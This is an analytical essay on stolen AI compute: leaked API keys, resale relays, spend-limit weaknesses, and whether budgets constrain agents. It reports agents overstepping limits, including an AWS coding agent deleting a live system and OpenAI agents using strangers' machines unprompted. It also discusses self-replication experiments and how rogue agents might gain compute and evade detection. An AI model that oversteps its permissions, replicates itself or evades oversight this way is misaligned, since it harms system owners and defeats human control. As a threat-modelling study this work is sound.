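In March 2026 an attacker stole an API key from METR, the organisation that later reviewed the Hugging Face incident. METR (2026) explains that one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented machine. A flaw in the AI-written software had silently disabled the login, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. The attacker prompted an agent to reveal its key. One such disclosure is enough for a theft, even though agents seldom gave keys away in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

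Over three weeks the attacker used computing worth about $600,000 at list price. METR's staff didn't notice because their tests normally use huge numbers of tokens and produce many odd errors. Not everyone could see on their dashboard when the provider was rejecting requests for exceeding the rate limit. And the model's developer had given METR the credits free, so there was no bill on which they could have noticed the extra use and, at the time, no way to put a spending limit on the key.

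Two customers of Google's Gemini models described much faster thefts. One was a company of three developers in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month. Tom's Hardware reports that its account ran up $82,314.44 in 48 hours in February 2026. The other had a small prototype that had been idle since November 2025. In the forum post *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, the owner says that somebody used its key for about 40 minutes on 28 April. Both accounts come from the victims, who had reason to present themselves as blameless, but they could see the amounts on their bills.

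| Theft | How long the use lasted | Charge or list price | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permiso's test key, 2024 | 2 days | $3,500 | $73 |
| Idle prototype, 2026 | 40 minutes | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Mexican company, 2026 | 48 hours | $82,314 | $1,700 |
| METR, 2026 | 3 weeks | $600,000 | $1,200 |

The thief who used the prototype's key ran up charges about seven times as fast as the one who used METR's, but the total was a hundredth as large. At the faster rate, three weeks of use would have cost $4.5 million.

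Google's automated systems suspended the prototype's project shortly after the spike, which must have been easy to spot because the project had used nothing for months. People at METR eventually realised that the extra use wasn't part of any test. In Mexico, the developers found the problem themselves, deleted the key and turned Gemini off.

### Warnings and hard limits

Rate limits can save a victim a lot of money, and probably did in the burst that CrowdStrike recorded, but they don't cap the monthly bill.

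A budget alert does even less, because it only sends a message. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes emails that go out at 50, 80 and 100 per cent of the budget. The thief who used the prototype's key was spending $150 a minute, which would have exhausted a $500 budget in three minutes and twenty seconds. An owner who was asleep or at lunch would not have seen any of the emails until the budget was spent.

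A hard limit makes the provider stop serving requests. The table compares the controls that OpenAI and Google offered in autumn 2026.

| Control | What the provider does at the limit | Main weakness against a thief |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a message and keeps serving requests | Someone has to read it and act |
| OpenAI hard limit | Refuses further requests | Spending can go slightly over |
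| Google Cloud spend cap | Pauses one service in one project until the next month | Rented machines that are already running continue to cost money |
| Gemini account cap | Pauses Gemini in every project on the billing account | The cap rises with the customer's payment history |
| Gemini prepaid credit | Stops every key when the balance reaches zero | Automatic top-ups can refill the balance |

OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that limits aren't enforced instantly. Google Cloud tries to enforce caps sooner by estimating costs from list prices, because the actual costs can take more than a day to appear in a customer's reports. It still bills the customer for anything spent before the cap takes effect.

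Providers can also remove hard limits. OpenAI removed its limits and then restored them on 22 July 2026, according to Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user said a project had reached $1,800 on a $1,000 cap. Customers there disagreed about how long the limits had been gone. One said no hard limit had worked for about a year, and another said they had worked until five days earlier.

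Baker also says that in July Anthropic added a way for enterprise customers to manage spending limits, and that in August Amazon added cost controls to its agent service. He says these two companies limit what a single run of an agent can spend, while OpenAI and Google limit total spending per month. A limit on one run protects a customer from an agent that gets stuck in an expensive loop. It would do little against a thief who starts a new run each time or calls the models without using the agent service.

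An account cap can be too high to help, as Google's caps show. Google's *Billing* lists a Gemini cap of $250 a month for a new paying customer. The cap rises to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment. After $1,000 and 30 days, it rises to between $20,000 and $100,000, or more. Payments for any Google Cloud product count toward the $100 and $1,000 thresholds.

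These rules make a small, long-standing customer a good target. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner of the website for a family tyre shop in Brazil says that its bill had been about $44 a month since 2020. At that rate, it would have paid roughly $3,000 by June 2026, enough for the highest tier. On 10 June, Google charged the family's card $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending. The total was more than 300 times the usual monthly bill but well below a $20,000 cap.

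A theft might even raise the victim's cap. When customers who pay after use reach their limit, Google charges them, and it usually upgrades them within ten minutes of their meeting the conditions for a higher cap. A thief who ran up $250 on an account a few days old could trigger a payment that qualified the victim for a $2,000 cap.

### What a thief gets from a $500 limit

Suppose a customer sets a hard limit of $500 a month and hasn't used any of it when a thief gets the key. The thief can take $500, plus whatever they spend before the provider's billing system catches up:

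maximum = limit + spending per minute × delay in minutes

Google says its billing data for Gemini can lag by around ten minutes. A thief spending about $29 a minute, as in the Mexican case, would use roughly $290 during the delay, for a total of $790. That is less than 1 per cent of the $82,314 the company faced. At the prototype thief's rate of $150 a minute, the total would be $2,000.

The customer's own use counts toward the same $500. If the company in Mexico had already spent its usual $180 that month, the thief could have taken only $320 before the delay, but the company's own product would then have stopped working until the next month or until somebody lifted the limit. Some businesses would rather risk a large bill than an outage, so they may set a high limit or none. The limit also resets at the start of each month, so a thief who stole a key on the last day could spend $500 that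 evening and another $500 after midnight.

Pooling keys weakens a spending limit because the limit applies to each customer separately. A relay with 55 keys, like the DeepSeek one that Sysdig found, could be used to spend $27,500 a month if every key belonged to a different customer with a $500 limit. Matching the $600,000 from METR's single key within a month would take 1,200 such customers. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* reports that Truffle Security, a security company, found 2,863 working Google keys in public that could send requests to Gemini. If each belonged to a different customer with a $500 limit, they could be used to spend $1.4 million a month.

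If every customer had a hard limit, a thief would need to keep finding new keys instead of relying on one. Entro's results suggest that bots already do most of the searching. The limits would hurt a large resale service more than someone running one agent, who could do a lot with $500 of computing.

### Getting around the controls

A spending limit works best against a thief who has only an ordinary key. OpenAI's reference page *Spend Limit* describes how a program with an administrator's key can delete the organisation's hard limit with a single request. On Google Cloud, somebody with the right billing permission can lift a spend cap. The cap then stays off for the rest of the month unless someone raises its amount. Each cap covers only one service in one project, so an intruder who can create a new project may be able to work outside it.

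Intruders have also raised quotas from inside a victim's account. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* recounts a case from Google's September report in which an intruder got into a company's Google Cloud account with a GitHub token that a developer had exposed. The intruder built an AI system in the account, including software for running agents, and applied for a larger quota of Nvidia GPUs through Google's quota management tool. The intruder then ran several large machines at the company's expense, and a spend cap on AI models wouldn't have paused them.

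Credentials that expire quickly help most when a key has leaked by accident and nobody has noticed. If a key lasts an hour and a bot finds it after Entro's average of 17 minutes, the thief has 43 minutes left. At the prototype thief's speed, that is still enough time to steal $6,450 worth of computing. METR's thief would have lost access within the hour instead of after three weeks, unless they had collected each new key through the way back into the researcher's machine that they had left themselves, which they could have done. METR has since shortened the life of its credentials and added spending alerts where it could.

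Identity checks at sign-up work only against people who need new accounts, as Parks and PurpleUrchin did.

### Who bears the loss

METR lost nothing directly, because it hadn't paid for the credits. The developer that had supplied them bore the loss. If supplying the computing cost the developer a quarter of list price, as SemiAnalysis's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic suggest, it lost about $150,000.

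The Mexican company's bill equalled 38 years of normal spending, and the developer said that paying it would bankrupt the company. Google's support staff cited the "shared responsibility" model, under which Google secures the cloud and customers protect their own keys. Google had not offered to reduce the bill when Maruccia reported on the case in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*.

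Shared responsibility is a reasonable rule for someone who leaves a password exposed, but it is less convincing for the many customers whom Google had told to publish their keys. TechRadar's *'$15K bill destroyed a solo developer’s startup'* explains that developers had long put keys for services such as Google Maps in public websites, following Google's guidance. If someone later turned on Gemini in the same project, the old key could run AI models as well. The tyre shop's owner says this happened to a Maps key from 2021, and that Google's software gave no warning. Google had told Truffle Security that it was acting to block leaked keys, but the shop's key evidently still worked.

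Disputes take far longer than thefts. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, another customer with an old Maps key was still contesting the charge two months later. Customers who pay by card may have already paid by the time they learn of a charge they could contest, as the tyre shop had.

Google now puts most new Gemini customers on prepaid credit, which limits the loss from a theft to the balance (at most $5,000) plus a small overrun. But Google recommends automatic top-ups to avoid interruptions, and a thief's use triggers them too. Customers can cap the monthly total of these top-ups. Prepaid credit is normally nonrefundable, and the only exception Google lists is for customers who switch to paying after use. Large companies that pay by invoice, whose accounts would be the most attractive to thieves, can't use prepaid credit or Gemini's spend caps.

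Who pays in the end makes no difference to the thief, but it affects how hard the provider tries to stop the next theft. If Google's costs are also about a quarter of its prices, the computing in the Mexican case cost it about $20,600 to supply. Google would then make about $61,700 if the customer paid in full and lose $20,600 if it waived the bill. Baker, whose company sells software that tracks what firms spend on such services, goes further and says sellers adjust spending caps to suit their own billing. Google's move to prepayment is some evidence against him, since it reduces what Google can earn from stolen keys, but it also spares Google from chasing debts like the $82,000 that three developers can't pay.

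## How far stolen compute raises what an operator's agent can do

The table compares the main cases. The skill ratings are rough judgements, and "unknown" means nobody has published a usable figure.

| Case | Compute at list price | What the taker paid | Duration | Skill needed | Did an agent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Parks, 2021 | Over $3.5 million | Nothing | About 8 months | A plausible story, some scripting | No, mining |
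| PurpleUrchin's free accounts, 2019–2022 | Unknown, perhaps $1 million | Unknown, probably little | Over 3 years | High | No, mining |
| Permiso's leaked key, 2024 | $3,500 | Unknown | 2 days | Moderate | Probably not, role-play |
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Over $5,000, says Microsoft | Unknown | 7½ weeks | High for the makers, low for customers | Unknown |
| Mexican company's key, 2026 | $82,314 | Unknown | 48 hours | Unknown | Unknown |
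| METR's key, 2026 | About $600,000 | Unknown | 3 weeks | Moderate | Unknown |
| Jet Night's supplier, 2026 | Nearly $1 million | Unknown | Under 8 hours, possibly longer | Moderate | Unknown |
| Customer of silver.inc | $1.67 to $2.50 | $1 | Unknown | Low | Unknown |
| Customer of Poison Claude | $6.67 to $20 | $1 | Unknown | Low | Unknown |
| Attack tool on an open server, 2026 | Unknown, probably small | Nothing | 15 hours over two sessions | High | Yes |
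| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026 | Unknown, perhaps $120 for the container | Nothing | About 5 days | High | Yes |

In the two cases where an agent certainly used the compute, the amount was probably small. In the three largest thefts of AI access, nobody knows whether an agent was involved. Maruccia reports that the thief in the Mexican case mainly used Gemini 3 Pro's image and text models, which is consistent with many uses, with or without an agent. So the claim that stolen compute makes agents more powerful is partly an inference. The thieves had enough access to run a great many agents, but the public record doesn't show that they did.

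### What an operator with $200 a month could get

The next table compares five ways for an operator with $200 a month to get compute. The last column shows how long each would take to supply the $51,800 that a job like the Bun rewrite would cost on Claude Opus 5.5.

| Source | Compute at list price | Time to cover the Bun job |
|---|---|---|
| Metered access at list price | $200 a month | 259 months |
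| silver.inc, at 40 to 60 per cent off | $333 to $500 a month | 104 to 155 months |
| Poison Claude, at 5 to 15 per cent of list price | $1,333 to $4,000 a month | 13 to 39 months |
| Anthropic's $200 plan, fully used | About $8,000 a month | 6.5 months |
| A stolen account at the rate Google observed | $100,000 a day | 12.4 hours |

The subscription row assumes that the plan's allowance is still worth what SemiAnalysis estimated in June. If so, the legal plan beats both resellers.

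One day's use of the stolen account, at $100,000, equals 500 months of the operator's budget, or almost 42 years. TechRadar says companies can run up $100,000 bills in minutes, while Google, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says "a matter of hours". Either way, an early cut-off doesn't limit the operator much relative to such a small budget. At $100,000 a day, the operator would use compute worth a month's budget in under three minutes. If the provider suspended the account after 40 minutes, as Google did with the idle prototype, the operator would still have used about $2,800 of compute, equal to 14 months of the budget.

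An agent doing the light coding work in Anthropic's pricing example costs $0.58 an hour, so one person would have to run nearly 7,200 of them around the clock to spend $100,000 in a day. A single agent running all month would cost $418. An operator with $200 could pay for that with a 52 per cent discount, which is within silver.inc's range, or with an ordinary subscription.

A $200 budget nearly covers one agent doing light work, so a stolen account adds little beyond a modest saving. That budget is far too little for a swarm, and a stolen account lets the operator run much more. The Bun job averaged about $4,700 a day at Opus 5.5's prices, so an account that allowed $100,000 a day could support 21 jobs of that size at once.

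### The argument and its third premise

Written out in full, the argument that a poor operator has a weak agent goes like this:

1. An agent can do more when it has more compute.
2. Compute costs money.
3. Operators spend only their own money.
4. So an operator with little money has an agent that can do little.

Stolen compute doesn't affect the second premise, because somebody still pays for it, but it does contradict the third. Some legal arrangements also contradict it. For example, Sumner's employer paid for the Bun rewrite, and a developer supplied METR's credits.

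Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion also has a problem, because "little" depends on the price of compute. An honest operator who switched from Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to Opus 5.5 in November could buy about three times as many tokens for $200, assuming the Bun job's mix of tokens. A limit that loosens this quickly needs regular checking, whether or not anyone steals compute.

Someone who wants to defend the argument still has several good replies.

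### Theft takes skill

Jet Night's customers can use stolen compute without stealing it themselves. Most people couldn't break into a company's cloud account, and a hobbyist who can barely install an agent is unlikely to try.

The theft may also be getting easier. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, probably after money, whose agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without human direction. But the attacker had first broken into an organisation's cloud and prepared playbooks for the agents to follow. I read this as evidence that agents save a skilled thief a lot of labour, but only weak evidence that an unskilled person could carry out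 such a theft.

People who try to buy or share AI access can end up giving their own access to someone else. Help Net Security reports that UNC6993, one of the groups in Google's investigation, ran a fake portal for people who wanted to join a group of AI users. The portal tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained a working access token, which let UNC6993 bypass their passwords.

### Providers and victims cut the access off

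Every stolen key stops working eventually, so a thief can't plan around one as a customer can around a subscription. Relays deal with this by replacing keys. The number they need is easy to estimate:

new keys needed per day = keys in the pool ÷ average life of a key in days

A pool of 55 keys needs about 27 new keys a day if each key lasts two days, and fewer than three a day if each lasts three weeks, as METR's did. The 2,863 exposed Google keys that Truffle Security found would supply the pool for about 104 days at the first rate and three years at the second, assuming they all stayed valid until the relay needed them.

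Unit 42, which calls these relays "transfer stations", has dealt with cases in which attackers added an exposed credential to one within minutes. The charges reached nearly $1 million before the victims discovered and contained the theft. If these victims are different from Jet Night's, losses on that scale have happened more than once. Unit 42 also warns that recent attacks on shared software packages, which copy credentials from programmers' computers when they install them, could supply relays for years. That supply shrinks if companies replace their keys when they hear of such an attack, and the calculation above shows how much a relay depends on how long each key works.

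Google expects the division of labour between thieves and resellers to keep the market for stolen compute growing. But the budget ratio doesn't account for outages, which are especially harmful to an operator whose agent can't pause partway through a job.

### Most careless users are not criminals

The worry about reckless operators is mainly about people who give an agent too much freedom, and few of them would knowingly buy stolen access. For these people, the evidence about theft does not much weaken the claim that an agent is limited by its operator's budget.

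The evidence about free accounts fits this argument less well. Hou and colleagues found 513 public projects that turn free AI services into something an agent can use, and the developers don't appear to be a criminal underground. A person can install one without thinking they are taking anything, though nobody knows how many people do.

This reply also shifts the argument from the operator's budget to the operator's honesty. If a hobbyist's agent stays small because the hobbyist is honest, we can infer little from their bank balance about what a dishonest hobbyist with the same income could do.

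### Each buyer gets only a share

Resellers divide a limited amount of stolen compute among many customers. According to Unit 42, a transfer station can make tens of millions of calls a day, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Suppose a relay uses $200,000 of compute a day and has 3,500 customers, the number claimed in one email for a relay in the Storm-2139 case. An equal share would be $57 a day, or about $1,700 a month. At Jet Night's price of $60, the budget ratio would be 29.

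An equal share of the relay's compute, about $57 per customer per day, is plenty for one agent but far too little for a swarm. A job that uses $4,700 of compute a day would take up the shares of 82 customers. But customers don't use equal amounts. If most of them chat for an hour in the evening and the relay doesn't limit individual use, one customer could take 82 shares for 11 days, and the others might not notice.

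Sharing therefore limits how many operators can get a very large amount of compute at once. It does little to limit the first operator to use a stolen account, or a thief who keeps the account instead of selling it.

### When more compute doesn't help

Perhaps the agent isn't short of compute in the first place, which would weaken the argument's first premise. Some evidence on this comes from an experiment by the research group Palisade. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could break into a practice server and install a working copy of a language model on it. The results below exclude attempts in which the model refused.

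| Model | Release | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The task was the same each time, and the improvement came from the model. An operator stuck with the oldest of the three could try to make up for it by spending more. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

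*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With Opus 4, ten attempts give a 44 per cent chance of success, and it takes about 29 to match a single attempt with Opus 4.6. Extra compute therefore helps a lot when a model sometimes succeeds, little when it nearly always succeeds, and not at all when it can't do the task. GPT-5.1 failed all 85 of its attempts, and it isn't clear that another thousand would have helped. The formula also overstates the attacker's chances on a real network, where each failure is another chance for somebody to notice.

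Stolen access can provide both more attempts and a better model. But if an agent's reach depends less on compute than the argument assumes, stealing compute helps less and a small budget offers less protection. Bollinger and colleagues cite a December 2025 incident in which an AWS coding agent with a routine bug to fix decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Fixing a bug takes few tokens, and an agent with the same permissions could have done the same damage on a very small budget.

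### A careless hobbyist

How much stolen compute matters depends on the operator. For a hobbyist who gives one agent full access to a laptop and doesn't check what it does, a $200 subscription probably covers everything the agent needs. The hobbyist could buy stolen access to run more agents, but would then have to think of things for them to do.

A hobbyist may not need a provider. The two smaller models that completed the whole task in Air and colleagues' experiment run on a single A100, a data-centre GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so $200 pays for 100 to 200 hours. Air and colleagues also think the models are small enough for the best consumer GPUs. Someone who already owns one of those GPUs can run an agent all month for the price of the electricity, with no account that could run out of credit.

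The budget limit is weak for this hobbyist, but more because of the permissions on the laptop than because of stolen compute. The hobbyist is more likely to be a victim of the stolen-compute trade than to benefit from it. The theft of METR's key began with a machine left open to the internet, a mistake any hobbyist could make.

### A criminal group

Criminals can make more use of large amounts of compute because they can attack many targets at once. Stolen compute also changes which attacks are worth attempting. Suppose an agent uses compute with a list price of *c* on each target and brings in *r* dollars on average. With a budget ratio of *B*, the group makes money on the compute if

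*r* > *c* ÷ *B*

If each target takes $5 of tokens and yields $1 on average, a paying customer loses an average of $4 per target. A group that gets the same tokens for less than $1 makes a profit, and a group that pays nothing has no reason to stop except the risk of getting caught. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is the same as for mining. It suggests that stolen compute would lead to more attacks on small targets that were previously unprofitable.

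An established group with a decent income could buy its compute, so the saving may not be decisive. Anonymity and freedom from provider bans, which Storm-2139's customers paid for, would matter more. A state-backed group could presumably pay more than $200 a month, but Techzine reports, citing Google's research, that UNC6508, a group affiliated with the Chinese state, runs downloadable models on infrastructure it has compromised so that commercial AI providers can't monitor what it does.

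Stolen compute helps a new group with little money the most. The group can use a stolen account to run a swarm of agents before it has earned anything, while an honest start-up would need an investor to do the same. It must first get into an account or find a reseller willing to supply that much compute, and the account's quota may be low. Within those limits, the group's savings are a poor guide to the size of the attack it could launch.

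### An agent acting alone

An agent that has escaped its operator no longer has an operator's budget, so the argument above doesn't apply to it. The question becomes whether it can get compute by itself.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat, according to a summary by Air and colleagues. UK AISI says such an agent would need money or compute, and would also have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install itself on new machines, and keep running there.

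Broadly, such an agent can get compute by taking machines or accounts, or by earning money to pay for them.

Air and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence on agents taking over machines. In their most realistic test, they rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a small downloadable model, Qwen3.6-27B, a single prompt on the first. The model broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself, and each copy did the same to the next machine until the chain reached the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

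At the quoted rental prices, the first machine costs $1 to $2 an hour and all four together cost roughly $5.50 to $10. If the other three had belonged to strangers, the person who started the chain would have had a budget ratio of about 5 while all four were running, and a higher ratio after cancelling the first rental. On the practice server, the same model succeeded in a third of the attempts in which it didn't refuse.

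Unlike the laboratory worm in Guan and colleagues' main runs, these copies ran their own models on the machines they took over. But the researchers made the targets easy, giving each one a single simple weakness, no defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. The prompt also told the agent where to look. Few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that an agent can reach, break into and run a model on.

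An agent based on a leading commercial model also can't take the model with it. In the tests with Claude and GPT models, the agent installed a copy of a Qwen model instead, so what survived would have been a different and usually weaker system. To keep using the original model, the agent would need stolen keys, and every request would pass through the company that runs the model. But Bollinger and colleagues note that the companies able to see this traffic aren't the ones that currently watch for AI safety risks, and heavy misuse of METR's stolen key went unnoticed for three weeks.

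The second route is to earn money. An agent that runs on one A100 has to make $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent, which is low compared with a human wage, and anything beyond that could pay for another copy. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that cryptocurrency would help an agent do this, because it could hold coins without a bank and buy compute from a seller who doesn't know that the customer is a program. One agent, Terminal of Truths, promoted a coin in its wallet until the holding was worth over $1 million.

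In their other examples, the agents lost money. One accidentally sent away tokens worth $450,000 when it meant to tip someone $100, and another lost $100,000 to an attacker who fed it a malicious command. Marino and Juels also acknowledge an objection to their own case, which is that authorities can exert control where people exchange coins for ordinary money or for goods and services. Renting a GPU is one such exchange, but the amount of control in practice depends on the seller, and some companies rent out powerful machines with hardly any identity checks.

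Cost matters more for a large model. A model with 5 terabytes of weights would need at least eight machines, each with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. At the prices in Air and colleagues' paper, they would cost $160 to $256 an hour, or as much as $6,100 a day. An agent running on such a model would have to earn as much as a successful business or steal on the scale of Jet Night's supplier.

Another objection to the rogue replication scenario is that growth makes the agents easier to detect. Thousands of copies need thousands of GPUs, and each rental, break-in and payment leaves a trace. Copies could split into small groups with separate accounts, so that finding one group wouldn't expose the rest. I find it plausible that some would then survive for a long time, but much less plausible that they would gain a significant share of the world's compute, because the companies that sell and run most GPUs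 would be trying to shut them out.

Whether current agents are capable enough is harder to say. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate that autonomous replication requires an agent able to complete tasks that take people weeks, and compares this with METR's finding that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That comparison is out of date, because by May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said its tests weren't reliable above that length. If the length doubles every four months, the rate Air and colleagues cite, it would go from 16 hours to two 40-hour weeks in a little over nine months.

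An agent that can replicate itself may not try to. Air and colleagues note that the UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even though the models' measured ability to do it rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's agents did use strangers' machines in July 2026 without being told to, but there is no evidence that they tried to move their own models there.

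A person could also start the process on purpose, and their budget would then matter only at the start. With $200, they could rent an A100 for at least 100 hours. Each replication in Air and colleagues' tests took 30 to 60 minutes, so that is enough time for at least 100 attempts. An agent that succeeded a third of the time would almost certainly get a copy running elsewhere, provided it could find enough machines as easy to break into as the ones in the experiment. The supply of such machines would limit the agent long before the $200 ran out.
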